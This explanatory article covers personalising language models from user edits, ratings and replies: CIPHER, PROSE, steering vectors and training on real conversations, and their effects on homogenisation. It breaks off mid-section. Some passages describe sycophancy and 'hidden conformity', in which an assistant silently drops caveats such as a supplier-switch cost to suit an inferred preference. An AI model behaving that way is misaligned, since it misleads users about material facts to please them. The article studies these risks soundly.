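# Personalisation of language model outputs from user feedback, and its effects on homogenisation

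## What does it mean to personalise a language model from feedback?

Personalising a language model means changing its output for one user based on information about that user. Users give some of this information deliberately, for example by writing that they want short answers. The system infers the rest from behaviour, such as a user's habit of rewriting the first paragraph of every draft. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues wrote *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024) when ChatGPT had only just gained a memory of earlier conversations and nearly all users still got the same defaults. ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected email, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

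Personalisation is appealing because a draft that already sounds right to the user needs less work. But a system fitted to its users may give them the answers they like to hear, or build up an inaccurate profile of them. People also disagree about whether personalisation makes writing more varied or more alike across users.

### One model, one default manner

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its input. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. The input consists of the user's request, any background instructions, and the reply so far.

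Kirk and colleagues write the probability of the next word as $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$, where $w_{<t}$ stands for all the words before it. Personalisation makes this probability depend on the user, $U_i$, as well, so it becomes $p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$. Two people can then type the same request and receive systematically different text.

Without that extra term, a shared model (one set of weights serving everybody) has one default manner, which training on human preferences strongly influences. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators compare pairs of responses. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, to these comparisons, then train the language model to earn high scores. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula. The probability that people prefer response $y^+$ to response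 $y^-$ for a prompt $x$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The function $r$ has no input for who is asking. Where annotators disagree, developers commonly take a majority vote before training starts.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses a hypothetical example to show a drawback of training on aggregated preferences. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats, the trained model will lean towards directness for everyone, including the 40%.

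How much personalisation matters depends on how much people disagree. In one dataset that Dong and colleagues examined, five annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. At least one of them dissented on 49% of the pairs, but the majority verdict still matched each annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time, so a personal model could add little. In another dataset, with eight simulated users, the majority verdict matched one user's choices only 33% of the time, which is worse than chance. Personalisation can help when people differ from one another and each person's preferences are stable enough to learn.

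### Where feedback acts: the input and the weights

Suppose an analyst uses an assistant to draft briefing notes. Every week she shortens the drafts by about a third, and much of what she cuts is caveats, such as that the figures cover a single quarter or that the forecast assumes stable prices. These edits are corrections, a term that also covers follow-up messages about what was wrong with a draft. Corrections can affect the assistant's next draft by being included in the model's input or by changing its weights.

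The simpler way to personalise a model is to change its input. The analyst can state her preferences in custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends for stable matters such as role, tone and format. A system can also infer preferences from her edits and store them in a user profile, a description that software adds to the model's input with each request. Systems with memory also extract facts from past conversations and retrieve them when they seem relevant. In the tests in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, the model can receive a profile of ten attributes, including age, profession and preferences, along with the three past conversations closest to the question.

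*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that records from other users can supplement this material when a user's own history is sparse. The analyst's "personal" drafts would then partly reflect the tastes of people who resemble her.

The other route is to personalise the model's weights. Retraining a whole model for each person would be expensive, so developers usually leave the shared weights alone and add a small user-specific set. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) avoids a separate training run for each user by using a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to produce the user's set directly from a profile. Gârbacea regards the two routes as complementary. Input space is limited, so systems have to summarise a long history and lose detail, and prompts adjust surface behaviour more easily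 than underlying patterns of reasoning. Weights can carry deeper and more stable changes, but they require training and storage.

Feedback can also change the weights that all users share. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. The analyst's deletions could therefore shape her own profile now and, pooled with other people's, the default style of a later model. Only the effect on her own profile is personalisation. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes edits from one person or a particular group, which teach a model that person's or group's preferences, from edits by an arbitrary set of people, which teach it general ones.

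A user can read a line in her profile and delete it if it is wrong, but she has no comparable way to inspect a change to several million weights. Even the input route is only partly visible. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details, and that the list of sources below a reply may not include everything that shaped it.

### What each kind of feedback reveals

Explicit instructions are the clearest signal, but people give fewer of them than a system would need. Users may not list all their preferences, as Misra and colleagues point out, and may not even be aware of them. The analyst, for example, may never have told anyone that she dislikes caveats, and may not have noticed it herself.

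Edits fill some of that gap. Misra and colleagues extract three signals from the model's draft $y$ and the analyst's edited version $y'$: $y'$ is an example of acceptable text, the user prefers $y'$ to $y$, and the distance between the two measures how much work the draft caused her. These signals can conflict. A user in a hurry may fix only the worst paragraph, making $y'$ better than $y$ but still far from what she would ideally have written. None of the three signals records why she made the change.

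Ratings are even less informative. A thumbs-down takes a second to give, but it doesn't identify the specific error. The analyst might be objecting to the length, the tone or a wrong number. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) makes the same observation about evaluative feedback in general.

Follow-up messages are a richer but messier source of feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort negative feedback into four kinds: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, or asks for something that was missing. They labelled 109 real conversations turn by turn and found that feedback made up more than half of users' later messages. Praise was rare and did not always indicate a good response. In one of their two sources, a site where visitors compare chatbots,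 some users praised the model for complying with harmful requests.

Another difficulty is that a complaint may concern a fault in the response or only the user's taste. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe, then adds that it should be vegan. The first recipe was not defective, and the next person who asks may not want a vegan one. They had a model judge which real feedback should apply to everyone asking the same question, and it accepted only 47.9%. (A human reviewer agreed with about 86% of a sample of its verdicts.) Much of the rest is useless or harmful when applied to everyone but could be well suited to a personal profile.

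Silence is the hardest feedback to interpret, because people may leave a response uncorrected when they are satisfied or when they have given up. Misra and colleagues assign an unedited draft an edit cost of zero, the best possible score. But participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why users of conversational agents give poor feedback, found it hard to explain what was wrong with a response, and one would stop trying once the system had got basic things wrong more than twice. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) cautiously treats silence, or simply moving on, as unclear, so the model learns nothing from it. Politeness can also mislead. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, the simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had completed their task, and 80% of the attempts selected as lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

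### Style, selection and stance

Whatever the feedback signal, personalisation also requires a choice of what to adapt: style, selection or stance. Style includes length, tone, format and vocabulary. Selection is which facts, options and qualifications are included. Stance is the position expressed in the text, including how strongly a factual claim is asserted. A single sentence from one of the analyst's notes can change in each of these ways.

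| What changes | The sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original draft) | Switching supplier will probably cut costs by about 8%, although this figure comes from one quarter and leaves out the cost of the switch. |
| Style | Probable saving from switching: about 8% (one quarter's data; excludes cost of switch). |
| Selection | Switching supplier will probably cut costs by about 8%. |
| Stance | Switching supplier will cut costs by 8%. |

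All three revisions are shorter than the original, and a system that had learned only "this user likes short notes" could produce any of them. The analyst's past edits don't show which one she wants. If she likes brevity, she should accept the version in brackets and also cut wordy passages that contain no doubts. If she would rather not hear doubts, she will delete even a three-word caveat and leave a long, encouraging paragraph untouched. There are also more innocent explanations, such as that she already knows the limitations or that her director has them in an appendix. Until the system has seen edits that distinguish these possibilities, "prefers short notes" and "dislikes caveats" are both inferences, and the second is bolder.

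Some designers try to avoid the problem by having the model learn only from changes of style. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps with planning and email, instructs its model to learn from a user's email edits only if they concern format and style, such as replacing "Best regards" with "Thanks", and to ignore changes of content. This restriction is sensible, but it depends on sorting the edits correctly. Deleting "probably", for example, can look like a change of style, but it also changes the content by making an estimate sound certain.

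Caution could itself be seen as a matter of taste. Gârbacea argues that liking acknowledged uncertainty can reflect valuing epistemic humility, that liking confident assertion can reflect a different relationship to expertise, and that both are legitimate. This is a fair argument about tone, and perhaps about how much a text should hedge, but it does not apply to the cost of changing supplier, which is the same for every reader of the note.

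OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, draws a similar boundary. Models should express uncertainty wherever it would or should influence what the user does, and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding counts as a lie of omission. Users can override this honesty default, but only explicitly. By that standard, the analyst may ask for notes without caveats, but fifty deletions do not count as such a request.

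### Variety, sycophancy and drift

Homogenisation is a loss of variety across a set of texts, measured against a stated baseline, such as texts that people wrote without a model. Job applications have homogenised if a hundred of them open in a hundred ways one year and in ten ways the next. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study the loss of stylistic variation across a population of authors, comparing them pair by pair. They also point out that some convergence is welcome, since shared conventions make writing clearer and easier to judge.

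It matters whether one measures variety between users or within one user's outputs. Between-user variety is how much different users' texts differ from one another. It falls if the analyst and a colleague in another department begin to produce interchangeable notes. Within-user variety is how much the texts or answers that one user receives differ from one another. It falls if the analyst asks ten times for ways to save money and gets the same two suggestions each time. Wang and colleagues call this second kind of loss preference narrowing, where responses tailored to a profile consistently leave out other useful options. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If an assistant always gives one user terse, confident notes and another user long, hesitant ones, the two users' notes remain different from each other, but each user receives a narrower range.

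Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when correction or qualification is needed. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that does not follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern, and the sycophantic reply praises it warmly without mentioning the departure. Hidden conformity means changing the substance of an answer to match a user's stated or inferred preference without telling them. The assistant that silently drops the cost of the switch from the analyst's note does this, although it neither praises her nor agrees with anything she said. It could at least disclose the omission by adding the line "caveats omitted".

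Drift is gradual change in the system's profile of a user, the user's own preferences or the model's behaviour, caused by repeated adaptation. The analyst's profile might begin as "prefers short notes", become "prefers clear conclusions" after a month, and become "does not want caveats" by the summer. By then the drafts contain no caveats for her to keep or delete, so her edits can no longer correct the profile. If the system also counts a lack of feedback as approval, it will record growing satisfaction.

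These definitions matter for the central question of whether personalisation reduces or adds to the homogenisation that a shared model can cause. A shared model probably makes its users' writing more alike. *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of email writing, cites an experiment in which argumentative essays written with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, were more alike than those written without it. Personalisation might counteract this effect. In the mathematical model of Thejaswi and colleagues, authors who all adapt to one shared system under the same pressures converge on a single style, but they can keep distinct styles if systems learn partly from each author's own text.

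That result concerns linguistic style, and the side effects of personalisation may cancel the gain in other aspects of the writing. If thousands of people shorten their drafts and delete the doubts, thousands of profiles will contain much the same two preferences. The analyst and her colleague could each receive notes in their own recognisable voice, but the same caveat could be missing from both.

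## How can a system learn from a user's corrections without retraining the model?

A system can learn from a user's corrections by using them to build a user profile, without retraining the model. After the user edits a draft, software prompts a language model to explain the edit in a few words, such as "brief, conclusion first", and reuses those words the next time the user asks for something similar. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, developed this idea into a framework, PRELUDE (preference learning from user's direct edits), and an algorithm, CIPHER. Much of the later work builds on or criticises their design.

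One reason to leave the weights alone is the expense of training them for each user. Another is safety, because fine-tuning could invalidate the tests that developers ran before release.

### From an edit to a stored preference

PRELUDE divides a user's work into rounds. In round $t$ the user provides a context $x_t$, which includes the request and any accompanying material, such as an article to summarise. The model writes a draft $y_t$, and the user edits it into $y'_t$. The cost of the round is the edit distance between the two versions. Gao and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited text. The aim is to keep the total over $T$ rounds as low as possible:

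$$\text{total cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$$

The framework assumes that in each round some preference drives all the user's edits, and that a model which knew this preference would need the fewest corrections. The preference can depend on the context, since the same person may want an informal tone for a friend and a formal one for a colleague. CIPHER tries to infer it by repeating six steps:

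1. CIPHER converts the new context into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content, and retrieves the $k$ past contexts with the most similar vectors.
2. The model merges the preferences stored with those contexts into one short description.
3. The model writes a draft based on the context and this description.
4. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER computes the edit distance.
5. If the distance is above a threshold $\delta$, the model receives both versions and a prompt to describe the preference behind the edit. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description from step 2.
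6. CIPHER stores the resulting description with the context's vector.

Without the threshold, a model given a draft and an almost identical final version would infer that the user has no preferences, when the draft had already met them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that CIPHER's threshold is 10 changed tokens. The analyst who writes briefing notes receives a 60-token draft about changing supplier and changes 24 tokens, mostly by deleting caveats. This exceeds the threshold, so CIPHER prompts the model to explain the edits, and the model outputs "brief, no caveats". A week later she requests a note about a similar contract. CIPHER retrieves that description, the new draft is short and has no caveats, and she changes only 5 tokens. She has changed 29 tokens in total, compared with 48 if the second draft had needed as many changes as the first. Because 5 is below the threshold, CIPHER stores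 "brief, no caveats" again, this time for the second contract.

Edit distance doesn't measure how much a token matters. Deleting "probably" counts about as much as replacing "big" with "large", and neither edit alone would trigger a new explanation. The second round scored well on the cost formula, but suppose the 5 tokens were a short caveat that the analyst put back because her director needed it. CIPHER would then have kept the preference she had just corrected.

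### What CIPHER saved in simulation

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds of summarising documents and another 200 of writing emails from notes. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and played the user. The simulated user's preferences depended on the source of the document, which the drafting model was never told. For instance, summaries of news articles had to be playful stories for young children, while summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be brief bullet points. The simulated user first judged whether a draft suited the preference and edited it only if it did not. Without that check, GPT-4 rewrote even satisfactory drafts.

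The table gives the total edit distance, averaged over three runs, for the version of each method that did best on the task.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description, inferred from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One description, updated from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits in the input, with no description | 38,560 | 30,949 |
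| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference in the input | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Compared with no learning, CIPHER reduced editing per draft by 31% for summaries (from about 241 token changes to 165) and by 73% for emails (from about 156 to 42). Using one preference description for every kind of document made the summaries worse than learning nothing, presumably because a style that suits one source can be badly wrong for another. When the model was given the true preference, its summaries needed only about 33 changes each, so it could follow the preferences well enough, and most of the edits still needed under CIPHER came from failing to infer them.

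However, good retrieval cannot explain why CIPHER's larger saving was on emails. It retrieved past emails of the right type only about 26% of the time, when random selection among four equally common types would be right 25% of the time. For summaries, it retrieved the right type 66% to 82% of the time.

A likelier explanation is that the email preferences were easy to satisfy. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, re-examined PRELUDE and found that some of its preferences, such as "clear", describe how models write anyway. They used a model to score how well texts matched the true preferences, from −2 to 2. Emails scored 0.86 when written with no information about the user and 1.57 when written with the true preferences in the prompt. A vague description of the user's preferences might close much of that gap.

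They also found that edit distance is a poor measure of whether a system has understood the user. GPT-4o wrote two haiku about hot dogs from identical instructions, and they were 17 token changes apart. One of them was 16 changes away from a plain one-sentence description of a hot dog. Across PRELUDE's tasks, the correlation between edit distance and the accuracy of the inferred preference was −0.43, where −1 would be a perfect match.

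### Learning from the user's own writing

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark, PLUME (preference learning from user memos and emails), that involves no editing. The simulated user and the model each write a text from the same material, and the model learns by comparing the two. They chose preferences that differ from a model's default style. For one simulated user, news summaries should be written in steps and in the style of a children's book, with a simile and with ampersands instead of "and".

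Their algorithm, PROSE, also produces a verbal description of the user's preferences, but it tests the description before storing it. The model compares its own text with the user's, revises the description and writes again, up to five times. It then splits the description into separate preferences, scores each one against the user's earlier texts and discards those with too little support. In one case this step removed "include personal details about characters", which fitted only one passage.

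The scores below are averages over both tasks and four models, again on the scale from −2 to 2.

| What the model receives about the user | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.00 |
| A description from CIPHER | 0.14 |
| A description from PROSE | 1.07 |
| The user's past texts | 1.37 |
| A description from PROSE and the past texts | 1.49 |
| The true preferences | 1.83 |

On a scale where 0% is the score when the model is given no preferences and 100% is the score when it is given the user's true preferences, PROSE beat CIPHER by 33 percentage points. Most of that gain came from better prompts. A version with PROSE's prompts but only one pass and no checking scored 0.74, so repeated revision and checking contributed about 12 of the 33 points.

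The user's past texts worked better than any description of them, except with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, where PROSE scored 1.35 and the past texts 1.32. This suggests that newer models may also write better descriptions. Past texts were better at conveying an overall form, such as a tweet, while descriptions were better at conveying tone, such as sharp criticism. A description also takes up about a tenth of the input space that past texts do, although PROSE used roughly six times as many tokens as the single-pass version to produce one.

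A user can also correct a description much more easily than a set of examples. Yeh, Ramos and colleagues (2024) gave 18 employees of a technology company *GhostWriter*, a text editor that maintains a description of the user's style. After every 100 new characters, a model analysed the document, and the editor updated the description if the model rated the new style as sufficiently different from the old one. Participants could also rewrite the description, request an update, mark passages they liked or disliked, and go back to an earlier version. The description changed 6.7 times per task on average, and about half of those changes came from participants' direct edits or requests.

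GhostWriter stored only one style at a time, and eight participants asked for several stored styles or ready-made templates. This fits PRELUDE's assumption that preferences depend on context. Five participants suggested a way to check whether the style description was accurate. A user can read the description "warm, conversational, varied sentences" without knowing whether her own writing is like that.

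### Steering the model's activations

Another method bypasses words and adjusts the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. To make a steering vector for a trait such as formality, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that lack it. They average the activations for each group at one layer of the model and subtract one average from the other. While the model writes, software adds the resulting vector $v$ to the activation $h$ at that layer:

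$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

If the strength $\alpha$ is too low, the trait barely appears, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. This method does not depend on an instruction in the prompt, which a model may stop following in a long conversation.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested 36 steering vectors on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, using preferences from PLUME. Traits that affect a whole text, such as a formal tone or a step-by-step structure, responded well. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the traits that responded badly in both models. The researchers had tuned the vectors on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. Many traits weakened when they applied the same vectors to PLUME's summaries and emails, especially the summaries.

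Combining the vectors for two traits also lowered the average trait score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining them. Methods that preserved more of the traits tended to make the text less coherent. On Qwen, one method kept coherence at 97 out of 100 but lost 40 points of trait expression, while another lost only 29 points but reduced coherence to 37. With four vectors, the typical number of preferences for a PLUME user, most methods scored zero or below on PLUME's scale, meaning that the traits were absent from the text or the text contradicted them.

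Prompts did far better than steering on the same benchmark, although the two studies differ in some details. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues put the true preferences into Qwen2.5-7B's prompt, it scored 1.75 for summaries and 1.95 for emails. Larger models, which Subbiah and colleagues did not test, might respond better to steering. Even then, steering would only change how the model applies a preference, and the system would still have to work out from the user's edits which traits she wants.

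### Edits start from the machine's draft

An edit shows what a user was unwilling to leave in a draft, but not what she would have written from scratch, because the draft had already supplied a structure, an order and most of the words.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated user who wants an article about hot dogs summarised for young children. The system has wrongly inferred that the user likes a question-and-answer format, so its draft consists of four questions with answers. The user rewrites the answers in childlike language ("a yummy snack") but keeps all four questions. When the user writes the summary from scratch, however, it has two ordinary paragraphs and no questions. A system that learned from the edit might therefore treat the wrongly inferred preference as confirmed.

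People also keep much of a draft when they edit it, as Baumler, Bao and colleagues found in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026). They asked 81 participants to do writing tasks in which personal style mattered, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. Participants wrote some texts alone and, for others, edited a model's draft until it sounded like them. The researchers then used a model trained to recognise authors to measure how similar the texts were in style.

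Editing brought out individual style. It moved the drafts about half a standard deviation closer to the participant's unassisted writing, and closer to that participant's writing than to other people's. Some people changed "cozy" to "comfortable", switched to British spelling or added religious language. But the edited texts were still about 1.4 standard deviations closer to the model's writing than to the participant's own. The measure may exaggerate this gap, since each person's unassisted texts were for different tasks from the edited ones.

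Participants nevertheless rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. If the system is meant to save work, a draft that the user is happy to sign may be good enough, and edit distance is roughly the right measure. If it is meant to learn how she writes, her edits will systematically understate how far the draft is from her own style, because every feature of the machine's style that she leaves alone will look like one she likes.

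Using the edits to change the weights does not avoid the problem. Misra and colleagues, some of whom also worked on PRELUDE, base their theory of learning from edits on the assumption that a user has at least some chance of turning any draft into the ideal text. In the hot-dog example that chance looks small. Learning from unaided writing, as PROSE does, is a more direct solution, but the user must either already have suitable texts or do the work that the assistant was meant to save.

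### What a short description leaves out

Even when an edit clearly reveals a preference, the model's description may not capture it. Gao and colleagues examined CIPHER's failures on summaries and found that most arose when the model described the preference behind an edit. It often wrote "concise" but missed "short sentences", and it frequently overlooked a preference for addressing the reader as "you". More detail was lost when the model merged retrieved descriptions. If some mentioned a "second-person narrative" and others just a "narrative", the merged version often kept only the general term.

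CIPHER's prompt for explaining an edit calls for a short phrase and includes the instruction to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used". The merging prompt then calls for the preferences that appear most often. These instructions probably filter out some bad guesses, but they also make it harder to capture the unusual habits that distinguish one person's writing from another's, so two users with quite different quirks could both be assigned the preference "concise and conversational".

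Mistakes can also last a long time. The simulated user's preference for summaries of scientific abstracts was a tweet-like style with emojis. It did not include bullet points, which were part of the preference for Wikipedia summaries. CIPHER's description of the preference for abstracts included bullet points in round 20 and still did in round 193.

PROSE's longer descriptions still only partly matched the true preferences. A model rated the match from 0 to 4, and the average was 1.49, between "slightly" and "moderately" similar. PROSE's writing scores show that a description at that level can still be useful, but it is not a full account of the user's style.

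### Simulated users are tidier than people

The main results for CIPHER and PROSE come from simulated users with fixed preferences. Both studies also included small checks with human judges. Gao and colleagues had three people edit drafts as well, but told them which preference to apply, so this test cannot show whether the system would have inferred the editors' own preferences.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with human and simulated users. In the simulation, GPT-4o edited 20 summaries of Wikipedia articles for a particular audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. The researchers compared no learning with two methods, putting past edits into the input and keeping a running list of inferred preferences. Both methods beat no learning after a single edited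 example, but did not improve further with more examples.

The 30 human participants each edited ten summaries. With past edits in the input, the last draft was not detectably closer to what participants wanted than the first. The running list did produce a significant improvement, but Gröner and Chiou doubt that learning caused it, because the eight people in that group had mostly cut sentences. The method also made the pages load more slowly, which may have driven away the more careful participants. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method helped.

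This result supports caution about the simulations more than any conclusion about CIPHER, because the sample was small, the researchers excluded more than half of those who finished, and they left out the retrieval step. But retrieval should matter less here, since each participant wrote for only one audience. Adding back the participants excluded for leaving the first summary unchanged did not alter the pattern.

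The difference between simulated and human users is easier to interpret. GPT-4o, acting as the simulated user, rewrote each text in the same exaggerated style, which is easy to infer from one example. When it edited for children, its summaries averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. The style may be even easier to infer when the same model makes the edits and explains them, as in this simulation and Gao and colleagues' experiment.

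The reasons for people's cuts are harder to infer. One participant shortened a summary of Google's NotebookLM, replacing its release dates with "somewhat new". From this one edit, the model listed eleven preferences. One was the "elimination of specific details", but the participant might have cut the details to suit young viewers or just to finish quickly. Another was a lack of imagery, which the participant hadn't changed, since the original draft contained none. In other cases the model correctly identified that a user had shortened the text significantly, but it did not record the lengths, and later summaries did not get shorter.

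Edit distance also correlated only weakly (−0.32) with people's ratings of how well a summary suited the audience.

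## What happens when a model is trained on its users' reactions?

A model trained on its users' reactions becomes better at writing text that earns good reactions. This often improves the text. People complain about broken code and ignored instructions, and a model that learns from these complaints will make fewer such mistakes. But people also reward flattery and answers that reassure them by leaving things out, and training strengthens those habits too.

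Training on users' reactions changes the model's weights, so it can capture habits that a short verbal description leaves out. Developers can train one model on all users' reactions, train a separate copy for each user, or train a shared model to make better use of user profiles.

### Rescoring an answer after the user replies

Ordinary replies are awkward training material. "Too wordy" tells the model that something was wrong, but not which words to drop. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, get round this by having the model rescore its own answer with hindsight. They call the method self-distillation, because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself. It has four steps:

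1. The model answers a request, and software records the probability of each token in the answer.
2. The user sends another message.
3. The same model receives the original conversation again, together with the new message and an instruction to use it as a guide. It does not write a new answer, but computes how likely each token of the old answer would now be.
4. Training lowers the probability of the tokens that became less likely and raises the probability of those that became more likely.

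If $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ the answer and $o$ the user's next message, the score of the $i$-th token is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns and $y_{<i}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the answer.

Suppose the analyst's assistant writes that switching supplier "will probably cut costs", and she replies, "Stop hedging." Suppose also that the model gave "probably" a probability of 0.5 when it wrote the note, and gives it 0.1 once her reply is in the input. The word's score is $\log(0.1/0.5)$, or about −1.6, so training makes "probably" less likely in similar notes. A token that rose from 0.2 to 0.4 would score about +0.7, and one whose probability didn't change would score zero.

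The scores are usually what one would expect. In one example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and the words "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" in the email receive large negative scores. When the user changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the scores for the email are close to zero. However, some changes of subject produce slightly positive scores, so the method sometimes treats them as mild approval. If the user leaves without replying, the model learns nothing from its last answer.

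### What training on real conversations improved

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They trained small open models on about 14,000 conversations containing about 50,000 user replies. One set of conversations came from the roughly 3% of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision, and another was a random sample. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights.

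| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but they came from messages that nobody wrote as training data. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved more on general requests, where its score rose from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score on hard maths and coding fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

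The users' replies seem to have supplied the useful information. The answers in WildChat came from the older models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and training Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers lowered its score on general requests to 18.9.

Training on all these people's replies did not make Qwen3-8B noticeably less truthful either. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, its score fell from 36.6% to 36.5%. But none of these tests measures whether a model agrees with a user who is wrong.

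### Fitting the weights to one user

The same method can adapt a copy of the model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write summaries for a simulated user who wanted them concise, casual and suitable for beginners. A judge model preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. The trained model did as well as, and sometimes better than, the original model with the full list of preferences in its prompt.

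The model also soon adapted when the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions. In a longer experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, over 500 interactions each, without losing the earlier ones. One of the three was a dislike of filler praise, such as "Good question," so the method can make a model less flattering if the user's replies discourage flattery.

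Like the simulations of learning from edits, these results probably overstate how well this training would work with real users. In each experiment, the same model played the user and judged the outcome. An actual person might also take months to send 200 informative replies.

### Turning conversations into better and worse answers

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, also learn from WildChat, but they first convert the conversations into pairs of better and worse answers. They do this in two ways:

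- **User-guided rewrites.** When a user's message contains feedback, the model rewrites its answer accordingly. The rewrite becomes the better answer and the original the worse one.
- **User-based rewards.** When there is no feedback, the model writes 64 candidate answers. A reward model scores them using a persona, a user profile based on past conversations. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates form the pair.

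The researchers then train the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The persona is part of the input throughout, so all users share the same weights and the model learns how to use a persona. In the personalisation experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues, by contrast, the weights came to fit a single user.

To test the result, Jin and colleagues had a judge model compare new answers with ChatGPT's original ones, using each user's history. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers suited the user better in 38.2% of comparisons. With a persona in the input, this rose to 62.5% after training on rewrites and 62.3% after training on user-based rewards. Training with rewards that ignored the user reached 54.2%, so about two-thirds of the gain from user-based rewards came from answers that were better in general.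 In a small study, ten human judges preferred the models trained on rewrites and on user-based rewards to the original Llama model nearly three-quarters of the time.

The raw feedback was too noisy to use directly because users gave harmful feedback or contradicted their own earlier requests. Training on rewrites improved the overall score by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. However, the researchers count signals "misaligned with common expectations" as noise, so the filter, like CIPHER's prompts, could also remove users' genuine quirks.

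Feedback is particularly useful when it identifies an error that anyone could verify. In a separate experiment, simulated users said which step seemed faulty in wrong solutions to maths problems, without correcting it. Training on solutions rewritten in response to this feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

### When one user gives too little feedback

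Most people give far too little feedback to train a separate model for each of them. Jin and colleagues trained a shared model on data from 1,268 users, most of whom contributed only a few interactions. The variety of users helped the model learn to adapt, and the same amount of data from ten users gave worse results. But the system still knows almost nothing about a new user.

One solution is to represent each user as a vector. The system can learn this vector as a latent variable, which it infers from the user's choices because it can't observe it directly. The vector can then help predict which answers the user will prefer, or find other people with similar tastes.

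Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, built a benchmark for this kind of borrowing. It contains 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight good answers each. To simulate people with different tastes, the researchers combined ten existing reward models in different proportions. The score that user $i$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i \, RM_b(x,y)$$

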